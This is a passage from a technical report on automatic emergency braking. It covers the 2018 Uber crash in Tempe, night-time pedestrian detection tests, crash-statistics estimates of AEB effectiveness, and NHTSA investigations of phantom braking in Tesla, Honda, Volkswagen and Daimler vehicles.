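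### A one-second delay to prevent false alarms

Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or jerk (the rate of change of deceleration) above 5 metres per second cubed. When the system detected an emergency, it held back its planned braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but received no alert that the second had begun.

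Uber told investigators it had added the delay because it feared the system would respond to non-existent hazards with extreme manoeuvres. It had some reason to worry about traffic behind its cars. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not give the causes of those collisions, so it is unclear whether false braking was to blame.

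After the delay, the car braked if it could prevent a collision within the two limits. If it could not, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, without using the available braking to make the impact less severe. The car therefore braked less hard when it recognised a hazard too late to avoid a collision.

In Tempe the delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The alert sounded, and the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

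A rough calculation suggests how much each restriction mattered. When the system detected the emergency, the car was travelling at about 70 km/h, some 22 metres from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of about 8.5 metres per second squared, which is above Uber's limit of 7 but within the 9 that police measured as achievable on that road. If the car had immediately braked at 7, it would have hit Herzberg at about 29 km/h. But the jerk limit meant that deceleration took 1.4 seconds to reach 7, so if Uber had removed only the delay, the car would still have hit her at more than 50 km/h. If Uber had also raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed, as it did after the crash, the impact speed would have been below 40 km/h. These estimates ignore any lag in the brakes.

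The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre may be reasonable in a system still under development, where engineers expect false alarms. It objected to combining the delay with a refusal to brake merely to soften a crash, which removed layers of protection. After the crash, Uber phased out the delay and allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable collision. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, Uber saw no increase in hard braking for false emergencies afterwards, but it was then testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and had changed much else in the software. At 40 km/h a car can stop in about 9 metres without exceeding 7 metres per second squared, so the result is weak evidence on whether the delay had prevented false braking at 72 km/h.

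### The AEB that Uber switched off

The factory system, which Volvo sells as City Safety, could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver and brake. It worked normally when a person drove the car but shut down whenever Uber's system took control. Volvo and Uber gave two technical reasons for disabling it. Both sets of radars used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems. The false alarms that led Uber to add the one-second delay were not among the reasons.

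Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done in 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles based on the video. The forward collision warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the AEB began braking at 1.4 seconds. Assuming the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations because it arrived late enough for her to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h).

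The AEB in the simulation started to brake only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system recognised the emergency, so much of the difference in outcome came from what each system was allowed to do next.

Volvo was assessing its own product in the simulation, and it assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. City Safety's pedestrian function covered speeds up to 43 mph (about 70 km/h), roughly the car's speed when the simulated braking began, so the case was at the edge of the system's range. The NTSB also reports that City Safety could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian, which seems hard to reconcile with simulated impacts below 10 mph.

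Tests on real cars give some independent support. The British organisation Thatcham Research staged the crash on a closed course with a standard 2017 XC90 and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In Euro NCAP's tests, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at speeds up to 60 km/h. The NTSB concluded only that a standard XC90 might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety said in an interview reported by Claims Journal (2018) that it was "possible" Herzberg would have survived.

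Uber and Volvo later removed both technical obstacles. Uber moved its radars to another frequency, and the companies set rules for which system's braking command takes priority. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, City Safety stayed on.

### The operator

With the factory AEB off and Uber's own emergency braking restricted, the remaining safeguard was Vasquez. Uber's procedures told operators to watch the road with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Video shows that Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked there 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. She last looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after.

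Streaming service records show that a television programme was playing on the backup driver's account throughout the trip. According to the NTSB, her personal phone was in the console. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reported her lawyers' claim that the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone on her knee. In either version, she was not watching the road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to avoid the collision.

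Uber had also made inattention more likely and harder to catch. Until autumn 2017, each car carried a second person, who recorded unusual events. Uber then gave that job to the operator as well, which let it run more cars. It had cameras facing the operators but seldom reviewed the footage, although its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 had found 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB cites research on automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that usually works. This research suggests that people are worse at spotting failures when failures are rare.

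Vasquez may also have misunderstood what the car could do. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), drawing on earlier reporting, states that she believed an automatic braking system was active when Uber had disabled it. But the NTSB ruled out her knowledge of the automated system as a factor in the crash.

The chain of causes therefore starts with an attempt to prevent needless hard braking. The delay, the braking limits and the rule against braking only to make a crash less severe all made such braking less likely, but they also made missed or weak braking more likely. Uber relied on the operator to compensate. In hazard analysis terms, it treated missed braking as controllable without making sure that the operator was watching, so the response to a real emergency depended on Vasquez looking up in time.

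### How the Board assigned the causes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. At the time of the crash, Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The other contributing factors the NTSB named were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

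Insurance Journal (2019) quoted the Board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions". A commentary on the website Visual Expert objects that the contributing factors omit the driving system itself, including the delay designed to reduce false alarms. That is fair criticism of the probable-cause statement, but the Board's numbered findings state that Uber did not adequately manage the risk from its software's limitations. They also state that the rule against braking to soften an unavoidable crash and the deactivation of Volvo's AEB both increased the risks of testing.

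Prosecutors declined to charge Uber and charged only the operator, Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

### What the crash says about AEB in ordinary cars

Production AEB was not running during the Tempe crash, so it did not fail there. The system that missed Herzberg was experimental and meant to do all the driving on mapped routes. Its software had a flaw that made it discard an object's history, and nothing in the investigation suggests that City Safety had the same flaw. A single crash also cannot show how often AEB misses pedestrians, and production systems have their own weaknesses at night.

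The argument that a driver is no worse off when AEB fails to brake than with no AEB is also much stronger for an ordinary car than it was for Uber's. An ordinary driver is still steering and controlling the speed, whereas Vasquez was supervising a car that drove itself.

Suppressing false alarms can also lead to missed hazards in production cars. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, which steers and controls the speed under the driver's supervision, drove into a lorry crossing its path near Williston, Florida, killing the driver. The AEB did not activate. According to *Savvy* (2024), a paper on the architecture of automated vehicles, Tesla explained that the camera had failed to pick out the white lorry against a bright sky, and that the radar had filtered it out as an overhead road sign to prevent false braking. Such a filter prevents needless braking under signs and bridges, but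 it can also remove a real obstacle that resembles one. As in Tempe, the car was steering itself, and the NTSB found that the driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation were part of the probable cause.

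## Pedestrians at night: hazards that automatic braking misses

Researchers estimate how often AEB in ordinary cars misses pedestrians either by driving cars at dummies on a closed track and counting the collisions, or by comparing the crash records of cars with and without the system. Most of the evidence from both methods suggests that darkness is the main weakness.

### Night tests on the track

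The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) added a night test to its pedestrian ratings in August 2022. The car approaches an adult dummy that is crossing the road or walking along it, with tests on both low beams and high beams. According to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022), four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, "superior", while more than half earned a basic score or no credit. The dummies always wear black shirts and blue trousers (Carrier Management, 2025), so a good rating doesn't show that a car will brake for pedestrians in other clothing.

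*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) tested three 2023 SUVs for IIHS: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. The researchers drove each car at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk. The dummy wore all black, all white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips around the limbs and joints. It came from the near or the far side of the road, under street lighting of 0, 10 or 20 lux (a measure of illumination; US road authorities recommend 20 at crosswalks). They tested all 24 combinations on low beams, and two more on high beams with the dummy in black. For each combination, a car got a third run only if the first two didn't give a clear result.

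The cars hit the dummy in 99 of 167 runs. The CR-V hit it in 46 of 55, the CX-5 in 52 of 59 and the Forester in 1 of 53. The table gives the average percentage by which each car slowed before reaching the dummy.

| Dummy and lighting | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black clothes, low beams, no street lighting | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black clothes, high beams, no street lighting | 40% | 68% | 100% |
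| Reflective jacket, low beams, any street lighting | 0% | 53 to 62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips, low beams, any street lighting | 0% | 0% | 100% in all runs but one |

The CR-V had previously earned "advanced", the second-highest rating, in IIHS's night test, but it never slowed for a dummy wearing anything reflective. The CX-5 hit the dummy slightly more often than the CR-V but cut its speed by nearly twice as much on average (41% against 22%), which a count of collisions does not show. The overall hit rate of 59% depends on the mix of outfits and lighting the researchers chose, so it does not estimate how often such cars miss pedestrians on the road. The comparisons within each car are more informative.

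Two motoring clubs have since tested other cars. For its *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), the American club AAA drove four cars of model years 2024 and 2025 at 40 km/h towards a crossing adult dummy. At night they avoided it in 60% of runs, compared with none in AAA's 2019 test. When the dummy wore high-visibility clothing of the kind road workers wear, the cars avoided it in 95% of daylight runs. At night the effect of the clothing ranged from better avoidance to complete loss of detection, depending on the car. Carscoops reported that the Toyota Camry avoided every collision at night. The 40% of night runs that ended in impact may include cars that braked and still hit the dummy, though Streetsblog USA (2025) described them as failures to detect it.

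The German club ADAC tested six current cars in the dark in 2026. mobiFlip's *ADAC-Studie* (2026) reports that all six stopped for an adult dummy in an ordinary high-visibility vest, but nearly all reacted too late or not at all when the dummy wore standard reflective workwear. All six detected a child dummy in dark clothes, but nearly all failed when it wore reflective clothing and a school satchel. Only the Mercedes CLA detected a child dummy in reflective clothing that ran out from behind a parked car. ADAC gave each car its own reference speed, so the results do not rank the cars against one another, but they do show how each car's response changed with the clothing.

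One of the cars that missed the child behind the parked car was a Tesla Model Y. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, named a later-release 2026 Model Y as the first vehicle to pass the new driver assistance tests in its consumer rating programme. The two cars may not have had the same software. Even if they did, the results could both be accurate, because a car can pass a fixed set of scenarios and fail in a slightly different one.

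NHTSA's recent results are less encouraging about the fleet as a whole. *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, published by NHTSA on 24 November 2026, states that model year 2025 vehicles had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. NHTSA gave this as a reason to propose a later deadline for its AEB standard. The announcement contains no figures for individual models, so it supports the general finding of the other tests but does not make it more precise.

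### Why a visible pedestrian can go undetected

A camera finds a person by differences in brightness, and someone in black on an unlit road differs little from the background. Street lighting can help if it falls on the side of the pedestrian that faces the car. US guidance therefore puts the lamp at least 3 metres before the crosswalk, so that the pedestrian looks bright against a darker road. When the dummy wore black, the CX-5 braked more in brighter light, as expected, cutting its speed by about 30% at 0 and 10 lux and by 84% at 20 lux. But when the dummy wore white, which should stand out more, the car cut its speed by only about 34% at every lighting level, so contrast cannot be the whole explanation.

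Headlights limit how early the contrast appears. Low beams point downwards to avoid dazzling oncoming drivers, so they light a pedestrian later than high beams do. The CR-V and the CX-5 each reduced their speed by about 40 percentage points more on high beams than on low beams. Kidd and Spivey also cite earlier IIHS tests in which cars braked later and less on low beams than on high beams or in daylight.

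Reflective strips cause a different problem. Safety clothing often has them at the wrists, knees and ankles because people easily recognise a walker from a few moving points there. Detection software cannot do this unless it was trained to. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have treated the strips on black clothing as separate pieces instead of one human outline, although they call the cause unclear. ADAC likewise suspects the software that classifies road users more than the sensors, and thinks updates could fix many of the failures. The results fit that suspicion, since the same jacket made the CX-5 brake harder on an unlit road but left the CR-V with no response at all. The amount of light reaching the camera does not easily explain that difference.

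Kidd and Spivey also suspect that the tests contribute to the problem. Test organisations use mannequins built to a common specification, and a developer who tunes software to them may end up with a detector that handles little else. They recommend varying the mannequins' clothes.

A second sensor can delay braking. Two of the three SUVs had radar as well as cameras. Radar alone is poor evidence for braking hard, because a pedestrian returns a weak echo and an echo from something stationary in the road could be a drain cover. If a car brakes only when its sensors agree, and the camera needs another few tenths of a second to recognise a person, braking starts that much later.

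The Forester uses two side-by-side cameras rather than forward radar for this purpose, and measures distance by comparing their images. This may let it detect a solid object in the road before it recognises a person. That could explain why clothing barely affected its performance, but a test of three cars cannot separate the effect of the sensors from that of the software.

### How a late detection becomes a collision

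The delays above are fractions of a second, and their effect depends on how much road is left. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, towards a pedestrian standing in its lane. The system needs 0.5 seconds from first detection to full braking, which covers confirmation over several frames and the build-up of brake pressure. It then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The distance it needs is

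distance = *v* × *t* + *v*²/2*a* = 6.9 + 12.1 = 19 metres

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay and *a* the deceleration. A driver needs about 28 metres for an emergency stop from the same speed, by the ADAC figure that Auto-Medienportal quotes, because a person takes longer to react. So the system has an advantage of about 9 metres if it detects the pedestrian when the driver does.

If the system detects the pedestrian from less than 19 metres away, the car hits them. The impact speed is the square root of *v*² − 2*a* × (*d* − *v* × *t*), where *v* is the car's speed before braking, *a* is its deceleration, *d* is the detection distance and *t* is the delay between detection and braking.

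| Distance at first detection | Impact speed from 50 km/h | Impact speed from 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 42 m | Stops | Just stops |
| 30 m | Stops | 50 km/h |
| 19 m | Just stops | 69 km/h |
| 15 m | 29 km/h | 75 km/h |
| 10 m | 43 km/h | 80 km/h |

Suppose the camera detects the pedestrian at 19 metres but the system waits another 0.4 seconds for a second sensor. The car travels 5.6 metres during the wait and hits the pedestrian at 34 km/h. A test would record a collision even though every component worked and the system detected the pedestrian.

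Whether late braking counts as a false negative depends on how late it is. An impact at 29 km/h carries about a third of the energy of one at 50 km/h, so the system has helped, possibly enough to save a life. If the impact is at 43 km/h, the system has helped much less. Detecting a pedestrian 30 metres away leaves ample room to stop from 50 km/h, but a car travelling at 80 km/h would still hit the pedestrian at 50 km/h. Most of the track tests use speeds around 40 km/h, whereas Streetsblog USA reports that more than 80% of US pedestrian deaths between 2018 and 2022 occurred on roads with limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or more.

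### Estimating the effect from crash records

Police reports record only the crashes that happened. To estimate how many crashes AEB prevented, researchers need to know how many the same cars would have had without it. That depends on how far, where and how their owners drive, and nobody has that information for millions of cars.

The usual solution is quasi-induced exposure, a method that uses a second type of crash as a stand-in for the amount of driving. For AEB, the crashes that the system should prevent are those in which the car runs into the back of another. The control crashes are those in which another vehicle runs into the back of the car, on the assumption that the car's own AEB has no influence on them. The estimate is

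effectiveness = 1 − (*S*₁/*C*₁) / (*S*₀/*C*₀)

where *S* counts cars that struck another from behind, *C* counts cars that another vehicle struck from behind, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for cars with and without AEB. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cars without AEB struck another 1,000 times and were themselves struck 1,000 times, while cars with AEB struck another 400 times and were struck 800 times. The ratio falls from 1 to 0.5, so the effectiveness is 50%. Comparing the 400 with the 1,000 directly would have given 60%, because it ignores that the cars with AEB were on the road less.

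The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which NHTSA and carmakers pool data, used this method in *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). Analysts matched nine carmakers' equipment records for 98 million US vehicles of model years 2015 to 2023 with police reports from 16 states, and adjusted for factors such as driver age, weather, light and speed limit. Cars with AEB had 49.1% fewer crashes in which they hit the rear of another vehicle, 55.3% fewer such crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 41.8% fewer with serious or fatal injuries. The overall reduction grew from 45.5% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6% for 2021 to 2023.

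The same study found a much smaller benefit for pedestrians. Cars with pedestrian AEB had 8.5% fewer injury crashes with people outside vehicles (95% confidence interval 3.6% to 13.2%).

An earlier IIHS study had found a larger benefit. Cicchino (2022), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, compared cars of the same models with and without the system, on models where it was optional, using both quasi-induced exposure and crashes per insured vehicle year. According to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), equipped cars had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 30% fewer with injuries. Streetsblog USA (2022) gives the reduction as about 32% in daylight and 33% on lit roads after dark. The study found no reduction on unlit roads at night, where about a third of US pedestrian deaths between 2015 and 2019 happened, or on roads with speed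 limits around 50 mph (80 km/h) and above.

Differences between the studies might explain part of the gap between 30% and 8.5%. PARTS also counted cyclists and people on scooters, whom a pedestrian system may not recognise, and it included models on which the system was standard. Buyers who pay extra for a safety option may also drive more carefully, which would make the system look more effective than it is in Cicchino's study. PARTS did not find that the pedestrian benefit varied with light, but it analysed few pedestrian crashes and used a statistical criterion that tends to miss real differences, so this result is weak evidence against the IIHS finding, which the track tests support.

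### Why the remaining crashes are not all misses

If AEB prevents about half of front-to-rear crashes, it is tempting to conclude that it misses the other half. The statistics cannot support that. Let *c* be the share of crashes in which the system was switched on and within its designed limits, and *m* the share of those that it nevertheless failed to prevent. Then

effectiveness = *c* × (1 − *m*)

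and many combinations give the same result. With an effectiveness of 49%, *m* is 51% if the system could have acted in every crash, 30% if it could have acted in 70% of them and only 2% if it could have acted in half. Crash records give no value for *c*.

Several things keep *c* below 1. PARTS had data only on factory-fitted equipment, so a car whose driver had switched AEB off still counted as equipped. Some crashes happen above a system's top operating speed, and the Volvo in Tempe was close to that limit. PARTS gives extreme speed and driver impairment as possible reasons for the smaller reduction in fatal and serious crashes.

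Some cars counted as equipped with AEB have also had weak systems. Under a 2016 pledge by 20 carmakers, described in IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph in a single test at 12 or 25 mph, so a car that approached at 25 mph and hit the target at 15 could pass. Many current systems do far better, but older ones remain in the crash data. IIHS has since introduced a harder vehicle-to-vehicle test, with higher speeds and motorcycle and semitrailer targets, to address the rear-end crashes that AEB still doesn't prevent. Of the first ten small SUVs tested, IIHS rated one good, two acceptable, three marginal and four poor.

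*m* also includes crashes in which the system detected the hazard and braked. A car that brakes from 50 km/h and hits the vehicle ahead at 15 km/h still appears in the police data as a crash, so in the figure for all crashes it counts the same as a car that never braked. In the figure for moderate or worse injuries, it may count as a success if nobody was badly hurt. This may partly explain why AEB appears more effective against those injuries (55.3%) than against crashes in general (49.1%). PARTS could not separate prevented crashes from those that braking made less severe, so neither percentage can be converted into a rate of missed hazards.

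The method also assumes that AEB does not change how often equipped cars are struck from behind. If AEB brakes without cause and another driver hits the car from behind, that collision counts as a control crash. The formula then overestimates how much equipped cars were driven, which makes AEB look more effective. If false and abrupt braking raised the number of times equipped cars were struck from behind by 5%, the true effectiveness behind PARTS's 49.1% would be about 47%. PARTS supports its choice of control crash with comparisons based on miles driven, and an error of this size would not change the conclusion that AEB prevents a great many crashes. However, the standard measure of AEB's benefit can count some of the harm from false braking as a benefit.

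## Investigations of braking for no visible reason, 2022 to 2026

Most false braking doesn't appear in crash records because it ends without a collision. In the United States, the main public record is owners' complaints to NHTSA. According to RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, the agency usually opens a preliminary evaluation if complaints suggest a defect trend, then moves on to an engineering analysis if the evidence warrants a closer look. Either stage can lead to a recall. FreightWaves' *NHTSA probes Freightliner Cascadia automatic emergency braking* reports that the agency rarely forces a recall, but manufacturers often recall vehicles during an investigation.

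Between February 2022 and March 2024, NHTSA opened five investigations into vehicles that braked on apparently clear roads. One covers Teslas, two cover Hondas, one covers the Volkswagen Atlas and one covers heavy trucks made by Daimler. NHTSA closed the Tesla case in June 2026 without a recall, and the other four appear to still be open.

### Tesla: braking by the cruise control

The largest set of reports concerns 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars of model years 2021 and 2022, and has little to do with AEB. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the notice closing the case, describes the typical complaint as involving a car at highway speed on adaptive cruise control, which holds a speed the driver has set and slows the car to keep its distance from traffic. With nothing ahead in its lane, the car lost 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds, and the driver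 usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA received 1,182 complaints and Tesla received 25,731, but the agency identified no collisions.

NHTSA attributes these events to Tesla's cruise control and to Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, the driver assistance packages that also steer. It distinguishes them from AEB because the unexpected slowing did not occur when these functions were off, whereas AEB monitors the road all the time, and because AEB sounds and displays a collision warning when it intervenes.

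NHTSA's investigation had a wider scope in July 2024, when its *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024) asked Tesla to state for each incident whether AEB had braked, and listed unnecessary emergency braking among the allegations. The closing notice does not give Tesla's answers, so outsiders cannot check how many of the 25,731 reports, if any, involved AEB.

Drivers call a sharp slowdown for no visible reason phantom braking whichever function caused it, but cruise control and AEB make different trade-offs. Cruise control routinely slows for traffic, often for vehicles far ahead. It can act on weaker evidence because a mild, unneeded slowdown does little harm. AEB brakes hard, so its designers demand more certainty. The earlier and gentler AEB that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed would behave more like cruise control. The Tesla record, with many complaints and no known crashes,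 is a rough guide to what might happen, although it includes a loss of 20 mph in one second, which is not gentle braking.

### Four investigations of AEB

The Collision Mitigation Braking system in the Honda CR-V and Accord uses radar and cameras, and warns the driver by sight and sound before it brakes hard (CBT News, *NHTSA investigates over 3 million Honda vehicles after 47 crashes reported*). In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into inadvertent braking that covered 1,732,000 of these cars, with 278 complaints, six of which alleged a crash (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2022). In April 2024, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis and added later model years, for a total of about 3 million cars. By then it had 1,294 complaints. Together with Honda's own records, the reports covered 2,876 individual cars, with 47 crashes and 93 incidents involving an injury.

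A separate investigation covers the Honda Insight hybrid and Honda Passport SUV. When it opened in March 2024, Claims Journal reported 46 complaints among 250,712 vehicles. NHTSA upgraded the investigation in January 2025 and added the 2023 Passport. By then, NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) listed 106 complaints and 475 individual vehicles. Three reports alleged a crash and two alleged an injury.

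The Volkswagen investigation began with the 2018 and 2019 Atlas, an SUV whose AEB is called Front Assist. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) counts reports on 264 vehicles, two of them involving a crash and eight involving an injury. In December 2024, the agency upgraded the investigation for the 2019 model only.

The last case concerns about 250,000 Freightliner Cascadia and Western Star 5700 trucks of model years 2017 to 2022. NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation in May 2023 and upgraded it on 23 October 2025. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) counts reports on 347 trucks, 24 of which involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. These are allegations, and the agency has not found that false braking caused the death.

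### Reports per vehicle and crashes per report

The raw counts are hard to compare because the fleets differ so much in size. In the table, each vehicle counts once, no matter how many times its owner complained.

| Investigation | Vehicles | Vehicles with a report | Per 100,000 vehicles | Reports of a crash | Crashes per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y (cruise control) | 695,000 | 3,547 | 510 | 0 | 0 |
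| Honda CR-V and Accord | about 3,000,000 | 2,876 | 96 | 47 | 1.6 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 161 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Volkswagen Atlas, 2018–2019 | 156,376 | 264 | 169 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Freightliner and Western Star trucks | about 250,000 | 347 | 139 | 24 | 6.9 |

Tesla owners reported braking for no visible reason three to five times as often as owners of the vehicles in the AEB cases, yet none of their 3,547 reports involved a crash. At the Honda CR-V and Accord's rate of 1.6 crashes per 100 reports, there would have been about 58 crashes, a difference too large to be due to chance. This is most likely because the Teslas braked less sharply or for a shorter time, although a closer check might also rule out some of the crashes that Honda owners alleged.

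The trucks, by contrast, have an unremarkable report rate, but about one report in 14 involves a crash. The share is similar among complaints made directly to NHTSA, at three in 32, which suggests that it is not only the result of haulage companies being more likely to tell the manufacturer about a damaged truck than about a driver's fright. For the CR-V and Accord, the equivalent figure is 31 in 1,294, or 2.4%.

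The differences among the three car AEB cases are much less informative. The rates of complaints sent to NHTSA are similar, at 43 per 100,000 vehicles for the CR-V and Accord, 36 for the Insight and Passport, and 44 for the Atlas. The wider spread in the table comes largely from the manufacturers' own files, so it partly reflects how each company logs and searches complaints.

### What a complaint count leaves out

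Publicity affects how many people complain. NHTSA had 99 Tesla complaints at the end of 2021 and 314 when it opened the investigation seven weeks later. The other 868, nearly three quarters of the final total, came afterwards. The agency notes that complaints rose and fell with a Tesla recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage. CR-V and Accord complaints also rose after that case opened, from 16 per 100,000 cars to 43, though the cars had been on the road for two more years by then. The share of these complaints alleging a crash hardly changed, from 2.2% at the start to 2.4% later. It should have fallen if publicity had mainly attracted people with minor grievances, but the initial share is based on only six crashes, too few to be reliable.

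Removing duplicates reduces 363 entries about the Atlas, drawn from owners, Volkswagen and injury records, to 264 vehicles. This keeps an owner who complained several times from being counted more than once, but it also hides repeated failures in the same car. NHTSA says some Honda owners reported the same failure repeatedly, yet the final count treats a car that braked falsely once the same as one that did so every week. The effect could be large for Tesla. NHTSA counts 25,900 reports after removing duplicates and lists 3,547 unique vehicles, an average of about seven reports per vehicle if those vehicles account for all the reports.

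Nobody knows what fraction of false brakings owners report, so the counts cannot be converted into a rate per kilometre. If the 3 million Hondas had each covered 60,000 km by April 2024, they would have driven 180 billion km in total, or 63 million km for each car reported. The worked example for ISO 21448 earlier in this report allows one false braking every 40,000 km. The Hondas would exceed that limit if owners reported fewer than about one false braking in 1,600. The reporting rate could plausibly be above or below that level, since few people write to a regulator about a jolt that lasted half a second.

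The complaints also include no check of what the sensors detected. A driver who saw nothing ahead may have missed something, such as a car that had just left the lane, in which case the braking would be a nuisance activation rather than a false positive. Motor1 pointed out that speeds, locations and cruise control use were unknown in the Insight and Passport complaints.

NHTSA has tried to fill these gaps by asking the manufacturers for recorded data. In *Information Request ID EA24002-01* (2024), it asked Honda for the stored braking event closest to each complaint. For each event, Honda had to supply the speed at the start and end, how long and how hard the car commanded braking, and whether the AEB or another system gave the command. In a letter to Tesla the same month, NHTSA asked for the deceleration, duration and speeds in each of 148 video clips that a Tesla investigation had judged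 to be false-positive slowdowns. Unlike complaints, such recordings can confirm that a braking was false, as researchers showed with city buses in Gothenburg.

### How NHTSA judged the danger

NHTSA closed the Tesla case, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It weighed the change in speed, the distance to the vehicle behind, the car's position in its lane and the driver's ability to override the braking. These factors overlap with the severity and controllability ratings in ISO 26262, but the agency assigned no ratings and relied mainly on what had happened on the road.

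The speed losses described in the complaints vary widely. Losing 10 mph in three seconds is a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, about what a driver uses when braking lightly for a red light. Losing 20 mph in one second is 8.9 metres per second squared, close to the limit of the tyres' grip. Owners' descriptions cannot establish how hard the cars braked, which is presumably why the agency wanted measured values for the 148 clips.

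The danger to the driver behind depends on how much of the gap disappears before that driver can respond. In a middle case, the Tesla loses 15 mph over two seconds and then holds its new speed because its driver has pressed the accelerator. If the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at a moderate 4 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by about 9 metres. The table gives this case and some variations, with both vehicles starting at 70 mph (113 km/h), where a one-second gap is 31 metres.

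| What the car in front does | Reaction time of the driver behind | Gap lost |
|---|---|---|
| Loses 5 mph in one second | 1.5 seconds | 3 m |
| Loses 15 mph in two seconds | 1.5 seconds | 9 m |
| Loses 20 mph in one second | 1.5 seconds | 19 m |
| Loses 15 mph in two seconds | 3 seconds | 19 m |
| Brakes to a standstill at 8 metres per second squared, and the driver behind brakes just as hard | 1.5 seconds | 47 m |

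A driver following one second behind avoids the crash in the first four cases but hits the car in front in the last. The Tesla complaints resemble the first four, since the cars did not come to a complete stop. This supports the agency's conclusion, though many people follow less than a second behind and some are looking at their phones.

The absence of crashes is fairly strong evidence that the risk per event is low. If one reported event in 8,600 led to a crash, the chance of finding none in 25,900 reports would be about 5%. Owners are also more likely to report an event that causes a crash than one that doesn't, so the true risk per event is probably lower than an estimate based on the reports alone. However, the reports are concentrated in a few thousand cars, so they are not 25,900 independent trials.

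A car that stays in its lane does not endanger the traffic beside it, so the main concern is the vehicle behind. Overriding the braking is also simpler if the driver only has to press the accelerator. NHTSA was less sure that this is enough in Honda's vehicles. In its letter, the agency asks which driver inputs cancel the braking and whether a driver must fully release the accelerator before pressing it again. If so, a driver already pressing the pedal would have to lift their foot first, which takes time and is an unnatural response to a car that is slowing down.

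Land Line reported a separate recall of nearly 2,000 Daimler trucks of model years 2025 and 2026 because faulty software could let the AEB brake hard without lighting the brake lamps. A driver behind would then have to judge the braking only from the truck looking larger, and would react later.

False braking probably injures people even when no collision follows. *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, a copy of NHTSA's summary of the first Atlas complaints, identifies rear impact as the particular risk. But the CR-V and Accord have 93 injury incidents and 47 crashes, so at least 46 of the injury incidents involved no crash. For the Atlas, at least six of the eight injury reports involved no crash. NHTSA does not describe these injuries, but hard braking that throws people against their belts, or an unbelted child off a seat, would explain them. A hazard analysis that rates false braking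 only by the risk of a rear-end collision would leave them out.

### What the manufacturers replied

Honda and Volkswagen gave NHTSA almost the same answer, that some customers possibly had an "inadequate understanding" of the system and its limitations. But the agency pointed to the many owners who said that their dealer could not reproduce the problem or had told them the braking was normal.

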